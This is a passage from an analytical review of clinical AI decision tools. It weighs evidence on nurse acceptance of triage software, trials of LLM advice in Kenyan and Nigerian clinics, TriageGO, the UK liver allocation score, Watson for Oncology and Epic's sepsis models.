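The survey most relevant to triage advice comes from Shanghai and covers nine hospitals that were piloting the same AI tool. The tool suggests an urgency level, and the nurse makes the final decision. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at these hospitals, and 162 (82.7%) returned usable answers. All had used the tool for at least three months.

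Nurses rated three statements on each topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The topics included whether the tool suited their daily work, whether it gave understandable reasons, and whether they could question its advice or report concerns without blame. Higher scores on all three were linked to a better opinion of the tool. The link was strongest for suitability, where nurses who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, an opinion of the tool 0.48 standard deviations higher. The difference was 0.40 for freedom from blame and 0.39 for understandable reasons.

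Nurses who like a tool may rate it highly on everything, which would create such links artificially. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nurses' answers about blame and reasons were almost unrelated to each other. Nurses' sense of safety also varied within hospitals but hardly at all between them. It may therefore depend more on the nurse or the shift leader than on hospital policy, and the survey gives no direct evidence that a new policy would help.

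Jiang and colleagues measured whether nurses intended to keep using the tool, not how often they followed or overrode it. Opinions may partly predict behaviour. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' attitudes to AI predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. In the experiment with an invented disease, however, these attitudes did not predict how much treatment physicians gave.

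### The reasons clinicians give

Many complaints concern how well the software fits the work. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025, ten of whom had used AI triage. One nurse said that windows kept popping up during data entry for a single patient, and that five or six other patients were queueing by the end. The US intensive care clinicians objected to the doses the software recommended. It had sorted past fluid doses into groups of roughly equal size, so one of its standard options was 75 ml over four hours, which a physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". They also wanted to reassess unstable patients within an hour or two rather than after four.

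Clinicians also want evidence that the software works. In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, an international survey with about 510 respondents, 65% were sceptical because of a lack of validation studies and 77% because earlier digital tools had disappointed them. Several of the US intensive care clinicians said they would judge a tool by its published evidence, and some wanted a randomised trial. Others would have accepted a link between following the advice and better outcomes, but the sepsis studies show that confounding can easily produce such a link.

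Clinicians have good reason to ask for results from their own hospital, since models for waiting times often did worse when researchers moved them to a new site. But local evidence may be a single memorable patient. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes how a nurse at UMass Memorial disagreed with KATE's rating of how severe a patient's condition was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and according to a senior manager, nurses "were definitely sold at that point". One case doesn't show how often KATE is right, and staff are less likely to retell cases in which it flagged a patient who turned out to be fine.

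Clinicians also commonly reject recommendations because the software lacks information. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the think-aloud study said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. Others mentioned how ill the patient looked. This is a good reason to override advice if the clinician has examined the patient, but a weaker one if the clinician has only the same record as the software, as everyone in the study did.

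Eight of the clinicians expected the advice to match sepsis guidelines, which generally put fluids before vasopressors. Software meant to improve on current care adds little if it only repeats the guidelines, but departures look like mistakes to clinicians who expect a match. The sceptics had the better argument here, since no trial had shown that the AI Clinician's departures helped patients.

Frequent false alarms make true ones harder to recognise. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, said there were so many false alarms that it was "hard to even tell when it's accurate" (*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Indianapolis Business Journal, March 2025).

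Legal responsibility worries both doctors and nurses. Only 42% of respondents to the anaesthesia and intensive care survey thought responsibilities and liabilities were clear. Healthcare Innovation reports that US physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust. One nurse in Shanghai asked who would be responsible if staff strictly followed the system's prompts and a patient's condition got worse because of a delay.

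Clinicians who are unsure about liability may reject the software's advice to avoid sharing the blame for its mistakes, or accept it to avoid having to justify a different decision. Mao and colleagues describe the second reaction among nurses who had the authority to change the AI's triage level. Without clear rules, experienced nurses hesitated to do so because they feared disputes afterwards.

Fear of discipline can have the same effect. Before nurses at UMass Memorial used KATE, managers assured their union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding it. These assurances may be harder to believe where software also monitors staff. In a survey reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026), 65% of hospital nursing professionals said that AI tracked their behaviour. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance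 of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses said that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. A nurse who knows that the software logs each override can't be sure how a manager will interpret it, even though monitoring is not itself punishment.

### When nurses cannot override the software

Some nurses say they have no practical way to override a system. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report for the AI Now Institute, begins with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She is working a shift she had asked not to work, after looking all week for someone who could override the scheduling software and finding nobody. The software assigns nurses to shifts, not patients to appointments, but a hospital that relies on human oversight of patient scheduling or triage would face the same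 problem if staff couldn't find the person with the power to change the result.

AI Now is an advocacy organisation, and its research here drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. Qualitative work like this can reveal problems that hospitals don't measure, but it can't show how common they are.

One system it examines is Timpani, which HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed with the software company Palantir. According to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, unionised nurses said that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Twenter's *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (2026) describes similar complaints from several hospitals.

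Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, requested 50 specific shifts over four months and received different ones more than half the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises a Wired article. Her figures are hard to judge without knowing how many requests a human scheduler used to grant. HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. Both sides could be right if leaders have the power to change a schedule but rarely use it. Records of how many changes nurses asked for, and how many they got, would help settle the question.

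An older survey suggests that the problem goes beyond shifts. Among nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). Nurses who can't edit a score can sometimes still override it, for example by calling a doctor to the bedside. They have little way to do so if the hospital uses the score automatically, such as to decide how many nurses a ward needs.

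Hospitals that report benefits describe a different arrangement, such as the one at UMass Memorial, where the triage nurse sees KATE's suggestion and decides. The same manager told TechTarget that triage accuracy had risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, and that nurses found documentation easier. These are the hospital's own figures, and other improvement projects were under way at the time. They don't contradict the AI Now report, because nurses may resent a schedule they can't refuse and still welcome optional suggestions.

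### What an acceptance rate can show

If nurses can't refuse a system's output, or are afraid to, they will appear to accept nearly all of it, however poor it is. Acceptance will also be high if the software recommends what clinicians had already decided. One physician in the think-aloud study thought developers could win trust by showing that the software matched the physician's own past decisions 95% of the time. Software built that way would have high acceptance rates, but it would repeat the physician's mistakes. For the same reasons, how often nurses agree with TriageGO, a triage tool used at several hospitals, may not reflect how good its recommendations are.

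In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026), clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI's answer, which researchers knew to be right or wrong. The clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and switched to its answer in 395 of them (79%). The AI was right in 379 of those 395, so the high switching rate reflected good advice.

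Rejecting the AI's advice isn't a sign of good judgement. When professors who specialised in ear disease disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents. When the professors rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

Clinicians may reject most recommendations because most of them are wrong or unnecessary. In the earlier example of 10,000 emergency visits, a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss 96% of the triage model's flags. A manager who looked only at the log might conclude that the nurse was hostile to AI.

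In the chest X-ray experiment, clinicians were no more likely to reject wrong advice from an AI than from a colleague, so this result does not show prejudice against machines.

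## Trials and before-and-after studies in working clinics

A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that patients do better. Reminder calls are fairly easy to test, because trials such as MetroHealth's can count missed appointments. Advice on treatment or urgency is harder to test, because it is meant to improve patients' health, which changes slowly and for many other reasons. One of the first large trials to look for an effect on health from an LLM took place in 2025 at 16 primary care clinics that Penda Health, a private network, runs in and around Nairobi.

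### AI Consult in Kenya

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow comes with advice that the officer can ignore. Red means a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the plan. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult showed a yellow signal with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

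*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2026), reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI decision support tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

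Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

The raw rates point slightly against the tool and the adjusted estimate points in its favour. This can happen when the two groups have different shares of their patients at clinics where failure is common. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

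| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic Y | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic. But most of the patients treated with it attend Clinic X, where failures are more common, so the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within each clinic, shows the reduction.

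The Kenyan trial had similar imbalances because it randomised clinical officers, not patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. A single officer could also affect the result. Each officer saw about 90 patients, of whom about two would have a failure. One officer with 15 failures would raise their group's rate by nearly 0.3 percentage points, more than the raw difference between the groups.

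The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, but it is still imprecise. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the overall average. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

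The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about clustering, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it.

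### Fewer rated errors, similar outcomes

The tool improved what clinical officers wrote. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

More specific measures of care didn't improve. Officers with the tool correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever, compared with 46% for officers without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for the others. These differences could be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the better-rated plans led to better care for these common problems.

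An earlier study at Penda found the same contrast. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Half of the officers at each clinic were randomly assigned to use a nearly identical version of the tool. Physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no recorded outcome. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

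Treatment errors were far more common than bad outcomes. The published reductions imply that reviewers found an error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Most evidently did no harm that a patient would report a week later, since many primary care patients recover regardless of what the clinician prescribes.

A rough calculation suggests that the tool would prevent few treatment failures. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, every failure results from a treatment error, and the tool prevents 13% of each kind of error. Failures would then fall to 17.4 per 1,000. If half of the failures had other causes, such as a patient being unable to afford the medicine, they would fall only to 18.7. A trial designed to detect a fall to 10 would probably miss either change. The null result is therefore compatible with the earlier study, but it doesn't confirm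 that the earlier improvement helped patients.

Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, so a follow-up call after 14 days can't detect the benefit. Some outcome measures may get worse as care improves. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients respond to whether they feel they got the medicine they needed. If the tool persuades an officer not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may look for it at another clinic.

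Some of the improvement in ratings may also reflect better notes rather than better care. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and in the trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. Reviewers who see only the record may rate a fuller note higher even if the patient received the same treatment. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes from the earlier study, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a larger reduction than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had already checked those notes while the officers were writing them. Agreement between two physicians on whether a visit contained an error was also only fair (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

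Finally, the trial may have understated the tool's effect. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. Officers in the earlier AI group had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the notes was marked red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. If the new randomisation placed some of these officers in the control group, they would still have known how to avoid those mistakes.

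### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. The panel didn't review visits marked green, so its ratings don't show how many serious problems the tool missed.

Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong, but she found them helpful only about half the time.

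Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel of physicians judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, meaning that they thought the officer lacked a good clinical reason for following, partly following or rejecting the advice. The published methods give no criteria for a good reason, and the result doesn't mean that 716 patients received harmful care.

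Partial adherence must account for much of the disapproval. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so even if the panel disapproved of every rejection, it also disapproved of at least 484 decisions to follow an alert fully or in part. Since the panel considered nearly all the advice sound, in most of those cases the officer probably followed only part of it. For example, an officer might add a missing temperature to the notes but keep an antibiotic that the alert flagged.

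The panel worked from records, which may not show that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it, so some of the decisions it called unjustified may have had good reasons. But unrecorded reasons alone don't convincingly explain a figure as high as 71.6%, which suggests that officers often didn't follow good advice.

The earlier study shows that managers can change this. In its first month, officers who saw the alerts left serious concerns unresolved almost as often as officers whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the AI group in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower after the coaching began.

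The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary use. A hospital that buys similar software without the coaching should expect a smaller benefit than the earlier study found. Such coaching also carries a risk, because officers ranked by how many alerts they resolve have a reason to follow an alert even when it is wrong.

### Plans judged by doctors who saw the patient

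*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers who read notes reach the same verdict as doctors who have met the patient. The study involved 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan, then received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later graded the health worker's original and final plans without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

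Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the LLM helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians, however, found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With 450 patients in this comparison, a reduction of more than about four points is unlikely. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer medicines but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

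Academic physicians also used written records to grade the plans for 59 patients. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

| Change after the LLM's advice | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points (not significant) |
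| Plans with a risk of short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points (not significant) |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points (not significant) |

Part of the gap between the columns could be chance, because there were so few patients. Much of the gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic reviewers valued that care more highly than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers better understood the long-term risks or the physicians had reason to think the extra treatment wouldn't work for their particular patients.

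Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the LLM's advice, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one (3.7%) was positive. When the researchers tested adults with possible symptoms, 10.9% were positive, so testing all of those adults would have found anaemia at a higher rate than following the LLM's advice did. The advice also led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the LLM had advised treating only after a positive test, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. Overall, the advice did not significantly change how often patients would have received the right treatment for malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

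The health workers didn't filter the LLM's advice well. About 53% of its suggested changes would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers adopted 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. Measured against the physician's plan, this is close to choosing at random. That standard is imperfect, however, because the physicians, like the health workers, failed to order a test for most of the patients with anaemia.

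No patient was treated on the LLM's advice, so the study can't show an effect on patients' health. It does show that ratings of written notes, which provide most of the favourable evidence for AI Consult, can overstate how useful a tool is to doctors who know the patient.

### TriageGO before and after

Triage software could affect patients more directly, because it changes who is seen first. TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins University, estimates the risk that a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, current medical problems and how the patient arrived. It recommends ESI level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level and the reasons for it, and may choose another.

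Taylor and colleagues published the main study of the tool in NEJM AI in 2025. It compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system during the 180 days before and after each one introduced the software, between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic evaluation, give the following figures, from which the first row follows by subtraction:

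| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest, so moving patients out of level 3 can shorten stays. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software. Shorter stays are a benefit only if the patients moved to less urgent levels didn't need urgent care.

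As in any before-and-after study, something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of people coming in with minor complaints. If all 7,840 additional visits were for minor problems, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4% even if the software had changed no decisions. This rise would be more than half of the observed increase. Minor cases also have shorter stays.

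The timing makes such a shift plausible. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period covered a pandemic winter, when many people avoided hospitals, and the "after" period covered the summer and autumn. The three departments started on different dates, so a single event is less likely to explain the changes at all of them. Adjustment also helps, but only for differences the hospitals recorded, so a new fast-track area or an extra doctor on the evening shift could still account for part of the result.

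Comparing nurses who often agree with the software to nurses who seldom do avoids confusing its effect with seasonal differences, since both groups work in the same months. But the best nurses may agree with accurate software because they would have chosen the same triage level without it, so a difference in their patients' care could come from the nurses' skill rather than the software.

Levin and colleagues used the study to estimate the software's financial value. Revenue rose by $15.4 million as visits increased. If most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, as hospital managers usually assume, the operating margin rose by $12.6 million. If each additional visit costs as much as an average one, as many policy studies assume, it rose by only $0.9 million. Both margin figures are estimates, because the researchers calculated costs from an assumed profit margin instead of measuring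 them.

The larger estimate also attributes all the extra visits to the software. Visits rose by 9.6%, but the adjusted 5% reduction in length of stay would make room for only about 5% more patients. Counting only those patients would roughly halve the $12.6 million, before subtracting the software's price.

Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded the evaluation. Two of its authors, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, work for another Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties from the technology.

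### Lower mortality reported in Istanbul

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports on 18,000 adults triaged by nurses at a public hospital in Istanbul in October 2024. The nurses used either Infermedica, a commercial AI system, or one of two standard scales, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) and the Manchester Triage System. The average wait was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 39% lower with Infermedica than with the ESI and 61% lower than with the Manchester system.

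These numbers are too good to accept without another trial. The study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, who would normally account for many of the deaths in an emergency department. Changing the order in which the other patients were seen seems unlikely to have prevented so many deaths. The paper also calls the study both randomised and observational, and dates its ethics approval to June 2025, seven months after data collection ended.

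The satisfaction scores are also odd. On a ten-point scale, every score was between 8 and 10 with Infermedica, between 7 and 9 with the ESI, and between 6 and 8 with the Manchester system. Surveys of thousands of emergency patients normally include at least a few very unhappy people. The table also lists scores for all 18,000 patients, but according to the text only 12,800 completed the survey. Until another hospital repeats the comparison, the study gives little reason to expect that AI triage will save lives.

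## Failures discovered after deployment

Most trials last a few months and cover a few sites, so they can miss faults that appear only over years or in a small group of patients. Researchers, doctors and journalists found serious problems in three systems that hospitals were already using: a British score that ranks patients for liver transplants, IBM's Watson for Oncology software for recommending cancer treatments, and a sepsis alert from the health-records company Epic. All three are older than the current generation of AI.

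### The British liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant allocates donated organs in the UK. In March 2018 it began to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named adults on a national list instead of a regional one. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. After the most urgent cases, patients are ranked by their Transplant Benefit Score:

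score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The score comes from a conventional statistical survival model, not AI in the current sense. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a surgeon can decline a liver for the named patient but can't choose who gets it instead.

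The formula counts at most five years of survival because its designers lacked long-term data, and this limit is the main point of dispute. Suppose a 35-year-old woman would live 30 years with a new liver and two and a half without one, while a 65-year-old man would live 12 years with one and nine months without. The transplant would add 27.5 years to her life or 11.25 to his. When only the first five years count, her gain is 2.5 years and his is 4.25, so he gets the liver.

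PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a 2024 study in which Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the effect of age. They used the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, together with synthetic data. The table gives the medians:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
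| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival after a transplant, so it leaves out the decades that a younger patient may gain. Both groups come close to that maximum, so almost all of the difference in benefit comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The researchers suspect biases in the waiting-list data, which may make that prediction wrong too. For example, if hospitals used to operate quickly on the sickest young patients, the records would mostly show how long the less sick ones survived without surgery.

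Putting the 65-year-old first is defensible because he will probably die within the year, while the younger patient may live long enough to receive a later liver. But if older patients keep joining the list above her, she may not get one until she is extremely ill. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, say that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Patients told charities that they had spent years on the list too ill to work, a harm that a score based only on survival does not include.

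NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that such decisions are difficult and that the system saves lives. Its best evidence is *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which found that waiting-list deaths fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. The improvement did not last in every year. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time, so the scheme may not be responsible for the worse years.

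The organisation also found faults itself. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the ranking and took eight days to remove. Unexpected results from an attempt to update the formula led statisticians to re-examine the choice of registration year for the baseline (NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for its liver advisory group). The updated estimates took effect in October 2022. In March 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) called for more transparency. In May, the organisation stopped taking into account whether a patient was in hospital.

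None of these revisions removed the five-year limit. A formal review in 2025 went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft, supports recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable in the score, take quality of life into account and let patients appeal. The charity also complains that some changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years. In the meantime, doctors could help some patients by giving them livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, because transplant centres choose who receives those livers.

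In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter criticising the score.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. By 2018 it covered 13 cancers, and IBM said 230 hospitals worldwide used it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

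The problems became public that July, when the medical news site STAT described internal IBM slides. According to Healthcare Dive, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented the slides about a year earlier, in June and July 2017. They mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's medical specialists and customers had noticed.

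According to the slides, the problem was the training. IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had trained the software on a few hypothetical patients instead of real records, and on the treatment preferences of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). Invented patients tend to have one disease and a complete file. If none of the invented lung cancer patients has kidney failure, the software can't learn from them which drugs kidney failure rules out. And where two treatments are equally good, the software learns from the specialists' preferences to recommend the one that the New York doctors favour, even if a hospital elsewhere can't obtain it.

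IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" and maintained that the recommendations drew on data from real patients. STAT found no patients who had died because of the advice. The slides are evidence of what IBM's staff believed in 2017, but not a systematic test of the software. IBM may also have corrected some of the faults before STAT published them.

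A year earlier, studies at a major cancer conference in 2017 had seemed to show that Watson could devise effective treatments, according to Cancer Health. Such studies usually measured concordance, which is how often the software recommended the same treatment as a group of cancer doctors.

Concordance does not measure benefit to patients. Suppose Watson's recommendations match those of a hospital's doctors for 90 of 100 patients. Its advice changes nothing for those 90, so it can only help or harm the other ten. Following it would improve care if it is right about eight of the ten and worsen care if it is right about only two, but concordance is 90% either way. Concordance also counts every disagreement equally, whether the software recommended an equally good drug or one that could kill the patient.

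Agreement with the doctors who trained the software is even weaker evidence, because it mainly shows that the software learned their preferences. To find out whether Watson helped, researchers would have needed to compare how patients fared with and without it, or at least have independent experts review the disagreements without knowing which plan was Watson's.

IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

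### The first Epic Sepsis Model

A sepsis alert prompts staff to examine a patient and consider antibiotics and fluids, though it doesn't name a drug or dose. Epic released its first Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression formula, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record to give a score. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert.

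Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). About 7% of the patients had sepsis, so for every 1,000 patients admitted, the model would flag 180, including about 23 with sepsis, and miss another 47 with sepsis.

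The gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from how Epic identified sepsis cases. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic used billing codes alone (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Billing codes are a proxy, like the cost of care in the program that underestimated Black patients' needs. They also don't show when sepsis began. The model also counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may be correct but too late to help. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after doctors had intervened.

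Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is about five in every 1,000 admissions, and staff would have to check more than 35 flagged patients to find each one. This could be worthwhile if a check takes a minute and early treatment saves a life, but only if staff keep taking the alerts seriously after dozens that find no such patient.

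### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Three studies tested it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in silent mode on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it in silent mode, without retraining it, on 31,951 visits to three other Boston-area hospitals.

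| Study | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged in advance | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, retrained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
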